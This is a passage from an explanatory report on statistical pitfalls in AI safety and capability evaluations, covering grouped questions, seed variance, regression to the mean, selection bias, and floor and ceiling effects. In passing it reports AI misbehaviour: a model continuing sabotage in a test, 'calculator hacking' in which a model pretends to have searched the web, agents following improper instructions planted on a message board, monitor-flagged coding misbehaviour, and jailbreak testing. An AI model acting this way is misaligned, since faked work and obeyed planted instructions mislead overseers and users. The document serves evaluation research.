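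Some grouping is less harmful. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but the correlation within projects is only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard errors on a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased them by only 10% on another.

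Those figures are for single scores. In a paired difference, a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both models, but the change in score can still vary between groups of questions. Kotawala measured this on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as the groups. For most pairs of neighbouring models, the changes on questions within a subject were almost uncorrelated. But for one pair with a gap of 6.6 points, much of the difference came from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621. With this correction, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. Unlearning that spares some topics would also concentrate the change in particular subjects.

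Rewordings of the same question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests whether further training has made models more self-interested, using 30 basic questions, each worded six ways. It treats the resulting 180 questions as 30 independent units.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of grouping from the test results only if there are a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a standard method, resampling whole groups. With tasks from two software projects, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from one project they never did, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. When Qiu instead took ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on both benchmarks. This correction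 was adequate for average accuracy but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which may be the more relevant measure for a persistent attacker.

### One training run is one observation

If a claim is about a particular finished model, the training run is not a source of noise, because only the behaviour of the model being released matters. But developers and researchers often claim that a *method* works, for instance that a type of fine-tuning removes dangerous knowledge. The method would have produced a somewhat different model with another random seed, so testing one model gives only one observation of the method, even if the test has a thousand questions.

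*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows that results from a single seed can mislead. The team fine-tuned a model on four different amounts of data, and the error rate on 1,000 test items seemed to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the data increased. When they repeated all four runs with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03%, 4.07% and 4.07%. These averages differ by at most one test item, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared.

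*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares sampling noise with the variation between training runs. Its benchmark of 1,000 questions implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Scores from runs that used the same recipe with different seeds varied roughly twice as much, which was about as large as the effect under study. All of that variation came from training, because the questions were the same each time and the model answered without random sampling.

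Adding questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose that runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points. A comparison of two recipes with one run each then has a standard error of at least 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, even with unlimited questions. To detect a 3-point difference between the recipes with 80% power, a researcher would need about 16 runs of each. If a study compares one fixed model with the models a method produces from it, as most unlearning studies do, only one side varies and about 8 runs are enough. Those runs would measure the method's effect on only that starting model. A claim about language models in general needs several starting models, and the sample size is then the number of starting models.

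Wang explains why significance tests based on questions can miss the effect of the training seed. Random variation in answers is independent across questions and tends to average out, whereas changing the seed can shift scores on many questions in the same direction. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seed, one benchmark produced more "significant" differences than expected by chance, although another produced fewer. A significant result for one pair of models can therefore reflect a real difference between those two models without being evidence about the methods that produced them.

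Scores can vary between seeds without putting the conclusion in doubt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained each model five times, changing only the seed. The largest gap was for a small Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the originals in every case, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Results for unlearning methods also vary with the seed.

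### How far printed error bars fall short

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also counts the choice of prompt and of AI grader as sources of noise. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected confidence intervals would be 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing for a smaller shortfall of 40 to 60%.

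Widening the interval around every published capability difference by that factor would be wrong. Messing's percentages are for single scores. In the safety application, most of the variance came from disagreement among three AI graders, whose fixed biases can cancel when one score is subtracted from another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader, prompt wording accounted for less than 3% of the variance, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest sample sizes.

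Confidence intervals can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing simulated using one AI grader and one prompt to judge conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary confidence intervals did reasonably well with 100 conversations, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval without correcting for the particular grader and prompt.

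The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results and allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The intervals in OpenAI's system cards also come from resampling only the attempts at each problem, and the company warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". If such an interval is used to support a safety claim about hacking ability in general, it omits the noise from the choice of problems.

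### Small tests and rare events

The rule of 1.96 standard errors on either side assumes that estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues checked the rule by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. The rule fails completely when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a model refuses 20 out of 20 harmful requests, the formula gives a compliance rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, gives the same answer because every resample contains only refusals.

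Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score. With p for the observed share, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 out of 20, this interval runs from 0 to 16%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every compliance rate as equally likely gives almost the same result. Twenty refusals out of twenty are therefore compatible with a model that complies with one harmful request in seven.

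The usual formula can also fail in large samples when the event is rare. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Opus 5 continued sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples are independent, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.05% to 0.32%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.04% to 0.49%.

For a paired difference, the relevant number is how many questions the two models answer differently. Suppose two models differ on only 5 of 1,000 questions, and the newer one wins all five. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.025, which looks significant. An exact test treats the five questions as coin flips and gives 0.0625. Kotawala found that with 500 questions and a moderate number of disagreements, exact and approximate tests all had false-positive rates within about a point of the intended 5%, so the choice between them mattered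 little. The choice still matters for borderline results. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points between two models had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test, and neither is strong enough evidence for a safety claim.

If an evaluator needs an interval for the difference as well as a test, Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian models that allow for pairing or for groups of questions. The intervals from these models had the most accurate coverage in their simulations. Most of the simulated data followed the models' assumptions, which favours them, but the models generally did no worse than the normal approximation when those assumptions were wrong.

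Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, describes a small study of whether a model does better on 60 mathematics problems when software checks its answers and replaces doubtful ones. An exact paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance, so an observed gain below 10 points could not be significant. The study would have detected a true gain of 5 points only 7.9% of the time, and would have needed 157 problems to detect it with 80% power. Sethi calls 10 points the minimum detectable effect, but the study would have detected a true gain of that size only 56% of the time, and would have reached 80% power only for a true gain of about 13 points.

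The model also got only four of the 60 problems wrong initially, so even a perfect checker could have corrected only four answers, for a p-value of 0.125. The three checkers that could replace an answer never did so on these problems, so the lack of a clear improvement was no evidence about whether replacement works. Similarly, if an unfiltered model gives four harmful answers in 60 tests, a filter that blocks all four and changes nothing else will not show a significant effect.

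## Regression to the mean and the choice of prompts, models and methods

Harmful answers are often too rare for an improvement to show, so researchers often build tests from prompts that have already produced such answers. These tests produce many more failures, but they also tend to show an improvement when the model has not changed.

The cause is regression to the mean. Francis Galton discovered it in the nineteenth century, when he found that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, and short parents have children who are taller. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* uses a simpler example, blood pressure. Two readings taken even minutes apart rarely agree, so patients selected for a very high reading will on average have a lower one next time, even without treatment.

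### The expected change when nothing has changed

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* works through the height example with illustrative numbers. Parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and the correlation between their heights is 0.5. A child's predicted distance from the average is the parents' distance multiplied by 0.7, which is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations (0.5 × 2.8/2). Parents 2 inches above average, or one standard deviation, can therefore expect children 1.4 inches above average, which is half a standard deviation for children.

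If the two scores have the same standard deviation, the ratio drops out. Subtracting the first score from the predicted second score then gives:

expected change = −(1 − r) × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between the first and second scores. For two independent runs of an unchanged model, it equals the reliability of the scores. Suppose r is 0.75 and prompts draw harmful replies 20% of the time on average. Prompts that scored 60% in the first run should fall by 10 points in the second, and prompts that scored 0% should rise by 5. Cacioli's easy and hard questions probably moved towards the middle partly for this reason.

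*Scientific Misunderstanding* objects that regression is often a poor explanation for a change in scores. It explains nothing unless some mechanism made the correlation between the scores imperfect, and the predicted direction of the change depends on which group supplies the average. One such mechanism is well known in language models, where the same prompt can draw a harmful reply once and a refusal the next time. But an evaluator may not know which group's average to use. If a prompt about chemical weapons draws harmful replies 30% of the time, the evaluator should expect its rate to fall when using the average for all prompts, 10%, but to rise when using the average for chemical weapons prompts, 50%.

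### A test built from one model's failures

Suppose that the probability of a prompt drawing a harmful reply follows a Beta(1,9) distribution across prompts, with an average of 10%. Most prompts rarely draw a harmful reply, and a few often do. A researcher sends each prompt once to an untrained model and keeps those that drew a harmful reply.

A prompt that draws a harmful reply with probability p is kept with probability p, so the kept prompts tend to have higher probabilities. Multiplying the original distribution by p gives Beta(2,9), whose mean is 2/11, or 18%. But every kept prompt drew a harmful reply in the first run, so the score "before" training is 100%. If the researcher runs the unchanged model again, the score will be about 18%, which looks like an 82-point improvement. The general formula gives the same answer. The correlation between two replies to the same prompt is 1/11,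 so the score should fall by 10/11 of its 90-point distance from the original mean, or 82 points.

Now suppose safety training halves every probability. The trained model scores 9%, and the researcher reports a fall from 100% to 9%, but the true fall is from 18% to 9%.

Collecting more replies before choosing the prompts reduces the problem, but how much depends on the rule for keeping a prompt.

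| Rule for keeping a prompt | Harmful replies in the first run | Harmful replies when the unchanged model runs again |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful reply out of one | 100% | 18% |
| At least one out of five | 28% | 16% |
| Five out of five | 100% | 40% |

Real failures can be more concentrated than this. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark organised by categories from regulations and company policies. It collected five replies to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 more. The overall rate of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen 2.5 and 0.63% both times for Gemma 3n.

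In the first run, 771 prompts drew at least one unsafe reply from Qwen, and all but seven did so again in the second. Their average failure rate in the first run was about 55%. A beta distribution fitted to the first-run counts implies a rate of about 50% on a fresh run, so regression would lower the rate by only about 5 points. If the researchers had instead sampled one reply per prompt and kept the prompts with unsafe replies, the same distribution implies that the rate would fall from 100% to about 66%. That apparent 34-point improvement is much smaller than the 82 points in the worked example, but still large enough to mislead. The models ran with little randomness, which makes replies more consistent. Settings with more randomness would probably produce more regression.

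Regression also affects the prompts that a model passes. Qwen gave no unsafe replies to 4,923 prompts when each was tried five times, but 790 of them (16%) drew at least one in the longer run of 150 attempts. An evaluator who looked only for new failures might conclude that the model had become less safe, although much of the difference comes from the model having more chances to fail.

People who try prompts by hand make the same kind of selection. In *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), 80 beginning programmers wrote prompts for OpenAI's Codex and saw whether the resulting program worked. The researchers then sampled 200 programs per prompt from each of five other models. Prompts that had worked on a student's first attempt succeeded between 31% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this drop comes from the change of model. Nearly 10% of the successful prompts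 worked less than a fifth of the time on the smaller models, compared with under 3% on the larger ones.

For four of the five models, prompts that had succeeded only after several attempts did worse than those that had succeeded on the first attempt. More attempts make a lucky success more likely, although harder problems also take more attempts. A tester who saves a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training) after it works once should expect a similar drop.

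### Running the unchanged model again

The remedy is to use the first run only to choose prompts, then run both the untrained and the trained model again on the prompts that remain. In the Beta(1,9) example, the untrained model's new score of 18% becomes the "before" measurement. The evaluator does not need to estimate r or decide which group's average applies. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* similarly recommends examining periods without an intervention, or using a control group, when evaluating medical programmes.

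The fresh run needs new random choices. If the evaluator has turned off the model's randomness, the untrained model will repeat its earlier replies and score 100% again, but almost any further training, even on something irrelevant, might change its replies to borderline prompts. With the randomness off, the evaluator therefore also needs control models that have had some harmless training.

Rerunning the unchanged model can also reveal differences in how the evaluator took the measurements. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a candidate model write the next reply in real conversations with OpenAI's models. They used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched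 the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers reran the released GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Its misbehaviour rates differed from those in the original traffic, and mismatches between the test environment and the real one explained most of the largest errors. Without these mismatches, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Someone who compares a new model's simulated rate with an old model's rate in real use could therefore mistake the effect of a different environment for a difference between the models.

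OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy for GPT-5.4 and warns of "significant biases" in its estimates. In tests of coding agents, the company therefore ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from the same starting points. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, nearly always at low severity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same design to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same 54,218 coding tasks, an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the flags are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI drew the tasks from past internal use without selecting for misbehaviour, so this result does not have the selection problem of a test built from failures.

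### Prompts that suit one model's weaknesses

Choosing prompts because one model failed on them can bias a comparison even if that model is run again. Suppose two equally safe models each always fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, but share only 50 of those failures. A test using only the prompts the older model fails would give it a failure rate of 100% and the newer model 50%. Rerunning the older model would not change this, because it fails on those prompts every time. A test using only the prompts the newer model fails would reverse the result.

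This matters because developers often test new models on the failures of old ones. OpenAI built its "challenging prompts" around cases in which existing models did not respond well. Failure rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts, while OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of its ordinary conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. GPT-5.1, the oldest of the four models in the comparison, had the lowest score in seven of nine categories. That could reflect real progress, the choice of prompts, or both. But the choice of prompts did not guarantee the newest model a higher score, since GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.4 in six categories.

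Williams and colleagues compared these challenging prompts with an ordinary sample of conversations. In 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change correctly seven times, hardly better than chance, and the ordinary sample 12 times. The ordinary sample's advantage is also uncertain, because an exact paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.0625 however the correct predictions overlap. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of choosing prompts because models failed on them from the effects of other unusual features of these prompts.

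For a fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected" for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. These held-out prompts test whether Astra learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, but they do not remove the disadvantage for older models if the held-out attacker was also targeting them. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is fairer in this respect because the attackers adjust their attacks to each model. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test.

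Repeatedly redesigning a test can have the same effect as selecting prompts. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents find a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to bring out the unwanted behaviour. If it judged the revisions mainly by how Sol or earlier models responded, the final version would target those models' weaknesses better than Astra's.

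Choosing prompts with a model that is not in the comparison can reduce this bias. For its fairness test, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. It then compared four later models, whose bias scores were 0.0128, 0.0100, 0.0088 and 0.0112 from oldest to newest (lower is better). The newest model did not have the lowest score. Even this design can favour one model if another shares more of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses, so a claim about ordinary use also needs a representative sample of prompts.

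### Reporting the best of many methods

Selection can also happen after measurement. Suppose a laboratory tries ten unlearning methods, each of which lowers a model's score on dangerous questions by exactly 35 points. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method will appear to lower the score by about 39.6 points. This 4.6-point overestimate is an example of the winner's curse. The average overestimate would be 1.7 points with two methods and 7.5 points with 100.

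Testing all the methods on the same questions can reduce the bias, because errors that affect every method equally do not change which one scores highest. If the errors correlate at ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 4.6 points to 3.3. The shared error still shifts all ten scores together.

The bias is also smaller when some methods are better than others. In the earlier example of ten unlearning methods, the true reductions and the measurement errors each had a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured reduction would then average about 4.4 points above the mean of the ten, and half of that difference would be real. Choosing the method with the best score is therefore still sensible, but the score tends to overstate how well the method works. A fair estimate requires measuring the method again after it is chosen.

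The laboratory needs to test the winning method on new questions, because the method may happen to suit the original ones and new replies to those would not correct for this. It also needs new training seeds if it wants to recommend the method to others. An easy way to get an unbiased score is to set aside half of the questions before comparing the methods and then score the winner on them, although with half as many questions the standard errors are about 1.4 times as large.

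Developers face the same problem when they save many checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training) and report the best one. Averaging the results of neighbouring checkpoints avoids choosing one that scored well by chance, and also reduces noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task from a single checkpoint of each run, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints. But the average describes a stretch of training, so a developer who releases one checkpoint still has to test that one.

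Choosing the best of several test settings can also inflate a score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much the model reasons before it answers. If more effort produces better answers, most of the best setting's advantage is real, but if several settings are about equally good, the highest score comes from the one that benefited most from chance. This bias largely cancels when the older model's score is also the best from the same number of settings, but not when the older model gets only one attempt. Reporting the maximum errs on the side of caution when the score measures a dangerous ability, but makes a model look too safe when the score measures refusals. Reporting the strongest of many prompting methods also inflates an elicitation gap.

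### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A researcher who tests only one method can still overestimate its effect if only statistically significant results are reported. In the earlier study, with 200 separate questions under each condition, the true gap was 8 points and the standard error was 4.9. A positive estimate is significant only if it is above about 9.7 points, so every significant positive estimate is larger than the true gap. These estimates average about 13 points, or 1.6 times the true gap.

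The exaggeration grows as power falls. If the true gap were 2 points, the same study would produce a significant result only 7% of the time. Those significant estimates would average almost 12 points in size, about six times the true gap, and roughly one in eight would have the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration is only about 12%, and wrong signs are extremely rare. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named exaggerated estimates type M (magnitude) errors and wrong signs type S (sign) errors in a 2014 paper.

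For unlearning and safety training, this filter makes a model look safer than it is, while for uplift and elicitation gaps it makes the danger look greater, at least among the results that people hear about. It can also lead researchers to make a follow-up study too small. A researcher who believed the 13-point estimate would calculate that 225 questions under each condition were enough for 80% power, but if the true gap were 8 points, the study would have only 40% power.

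## Floors, ceilings and the scale on which a difference is stated

A large study with no selection bias can still give a misleading difference if the test leaves too little room for scores to move. Floor and ceiling effects are the loss of information when scores are near the lowest or highest value a test allows. They can hide a real change, and they make a 4-point gain mean different things at different starting scores.

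### Guessing and the floor

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

In the earlier unlearning example, the model's raw score fell from 64% to 27%, and its corrected score fell from 52% to 2.7%. The correction increases both the drop (from 37 points to 49) and its standard error by a third, so statistical significance does not change. However, the proportional drop rises from 58% of the starting score to 95%.

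The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all four options. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question and guesses between the other two will score 50%. Its corrected score will be 33%, the same as if it knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. A model that refuses half of the questions and guesses on the others will score 12.5%, for a corrected score of −17%. A score well below 25% therefore points to refusals, a broken answer format or systematic errors more than to ignorance. Even a model that scores 25% after unlearning may have knowledge that multiple-choice questions do not bring out.

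The floor for open-ended tasks is zero. If hardly anyone finishes a task with or without AI, as can happen in a laboratory trial, AI could help people with the early steps without changing how many finish.

### Little room near the ceiling

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a better prompt doubles a model's odds of answering correctly, a model that started at 50% will rise to 67%, an elicitation gap of 17 points, while one that started at 95% will rise only to 97.4%, a gap of 2.4 points. A study that used separate questions for each condition would need about 130 questions per condition to detect the larger gap with 80% power and about 960 to detect the smaller one. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, even a perfect model would score only about 97%, and the smaller gap would mostly disappear.

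A 2-point gap may fairly measure the prompt's effect on these questions, but the effect could be large on harder ones. A test similarly understates uplift when people already do well without AI. Individual questions can also be at the floor or ceiling, as more than half were in each of Cacioli's comparisons.

### The same four points on different scales

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so the same percentage-point difference is larger in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

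| Scale | From 50% to 54% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +4 | +4 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.16 | +1.65 |

The two gains are equal in percentage points. The first looks larger as a ratio of success rates, but the second, from 95% to 99%, is about ten times as large in log-odds. The second also cuts the failure rate to a fifth, from 5% to 1%.

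Reducing failures matters a great deal when a task has many steps. If an AI agent must complete 20 steps in a row, each with an independent 95% chance of success and no chance to recover from a mistake, it will finish 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Going from 50% to 54% per step makes no practical difference, since the agent would finish less than once in 100,000 attempts either way.

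### Whether an intervention helped one model more than another

Suppose a new prompt raises model A's score from 50% to 70% and model B's from 90% to 98%. A gained more in percentage points (20 against 8), but B gained twice as much in log-odds (1.69 against 0.85). If B had reached only 95.5%, the two gains would have been equal in log-odds, although A's would still have been 14.5 percentage points larger.

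Statisticians use the term interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as in "the prompt helped A more than B". Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many such statements depend on an unstated choice of scale. In Loftus's example, people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the chance of a correct answer falls further in one condition than in the other. The researcher wants to know whether the quality of the stored information also declines faster in that condition, but observes only how often people answer correctly. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the quality of the information to the chance of a correct answer. With two of them, people forgot faster in that condition. With the third they forgot at the same rate in both conditions, and with the fourth they forgot more slowly in that condition.

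If a researcher knows only that higher quality means more correct answers, the claim that a prompt helped one model more than another is safe only when the order of the results changes, which is called a crossover interaction. Suppose the prompt raises model A from 50% to 70% and model B from 55% to 65%. A starts behind B and finishes ahead, so A gained more on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. The same holds if the prompt helps A and harms B. The claim that the prompt helped both models needs no crossover, because a rise on one such scale is a rise on all of them.

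Converting scores to log-odds does not solve the problem by itself. Loftus pointed out that knowing the curve relating ability to score is S-shaped is no better than knowing that it rises, because such a curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another. Researchers can transform the scores and compare the gains only if they know the exact curve. "B gained more in log-odds" correctly describes the data, but it shows that B gained more ability only if the logistic curve is the right one.

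Psychologists still run into this problem. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, explain that interactions can appear or disappear depending on how the outcome is scaled, and Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a statistical model that doesn't suit the outcome scale can produce many false positives. If a prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor for A and B, an analysis in percentage points will show a larger gain for A, and a larger sample will only make that difference more statistically significant. Claims that AI helps novices more than experts, or that safety training works better on large models than on small ones, have the same weakness when the starting rates are far apart.

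### Which scale suits which safety question

People can also pick the scale that suits them without reporting anything false. If 1% of novices complete a dangerous task with the internet alone and 3% complete it with an AI model, a developer can report an uplift of two percentage points, a critic can report that AI triples the success rate, and someone who counts failures can report that they fell by 2%.

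How serious the change is depends more on the number of attempts. Among 10,000 people who try, the model would lead to 200 more successes, while among ten it would probably lead to none. Sampling noise also matters, especially for ratios with a small denominator. If the rates come from 1 success in 100 people and 3 in 100, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 28 for the ratio and from about −2 to 6 points for the difference.

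| Safety question | Suitable scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many more attacks would succeed? | Percentage points, multiplied by the number of attempts | This gives the number of extra successes |
| How much does a safeguard slow down someone who keeps trying? | Ratio of the rates at which attacks get through | Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the average number of independent attempts needed from 20 to 100 |
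| How much knowledge does unlearning leave? | Score above the guessing rate | A score of 27% is close to zero on a four-option test and far from it on an open-ended one |
| Could better prompting take a model over a danger threshold? | The scale of the threshold itself | The highest score reached matters more than the size of the gap |
| Did an intervention help one model more than another? | Log-odds and percentage points together | If they disagree, the conclusion depends on the scale |

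In each case, a report that gives both original rates lets readers work out the other scales for themselves.

A study can also avoid a fixed top score by measuring time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task. It also had no group without AI, so it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. A speed-up can also exaggerate a difference if progress levels off, because a slightly better result may then take hours longer to reach.

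### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. Stanford AIMS Lab explains why a test can be unreliable for those models even if its overall reliability is high. A question that a model answers correctly with probability P contributes P(1 − P) to the test's information about that model's ability. The total for 100 questions is 25 if P is 50% on each, but about 2 if P is 98%. If the models' abilities have a variance of 1 in log-odds, this lowers the reliability from 0.96 to 0.49.

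On a 100-question benchmark, as a model's score rises from 50% to 98%, the standard error of the score shrinks from 5 points to 1.4, but the standard error of the model's ability, measured in log-odds, grows from 0.2 to 0.7. The error bars printed on the score therefore make it look more precise as the test becomes worse at separating strong models.

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, becomes less precise as models come close to solving all the tasks in the test. METR gives models tasks that human experts have timed or estimated, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves to locate that point. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Its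 estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a horizon five times as long was consistent with the data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation, and adds that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated their human times rather than measuring them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

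METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but are also getting harder to measure. Automatic scoring does not work well for the new tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. This result is at the floor, where a count of useful designs cannot separate a model that nearly succeeded from one that was nowhere close. An evaluator would need a finer score to see progress before the first success.

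Biology benchmarks can no longer serve as "rule-out" tests, like the AI research tasks that Anthropic stopped relying on. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score does not show that the danger is real, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help a novice do the laboratory work. A benchmark on which models beat experts may still leave room for higher scores and rank models correctly, but the percentage of experts outperformed reaches its ceiling once a model beats all of them. Replacing these benchmarks is expensive, since METR puts the cost of one at $2.9 million and models seem to beat most new ones within months.

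### What item response models can repair

Item response models estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. A common extension adds a guessing rate, so that an AI model with very low ability still scores 25% on four-option questions.

These models can put AI systems that took different tests on one scale, provided the tests share enough questions or enough test-takers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this way, but it still needs tests that suit a wide range of AI systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but described the shortage of benchmarks that cover enough AI systems as the limiting factor.

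A statistical model cannot recover information that the test did not collect. If an AI model answers every question correctly, a higher ability always fits the data better, so the estimate is infinite unless the analyst adds an assumption about which abilities are plausible. Changes to the analysis tend to matter less than missing hard tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with an interval whose upper end is 12 times its lower end.

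Item response models do not settle what counts as an equal step either. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in log-odds look like steady progress. In odds, the same abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which look like accelerating progress. The model predicts every answer equally well on both scales, so the data cannot show which one has equal steps, which is the problem Loftus described.

METR's use of human time gives the scale a practical meaning, but equal steps in time need not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI rose with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.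 They also found no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current ones will follow the same pattern.

Their reanalysis largely supports METR's overall picture. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their time horizons, and adjusted the units to match, the chart was almost identical to METR's. The correction matters most for older models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

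The remedy for current models is to use harder questions. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends choosing questions whose difficulty matches the models being compared. By the lab's formula, eight questions that a model gets right half the time give as much information about its ability as 100 that it gets right 98% of the time.

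## Unlearning success

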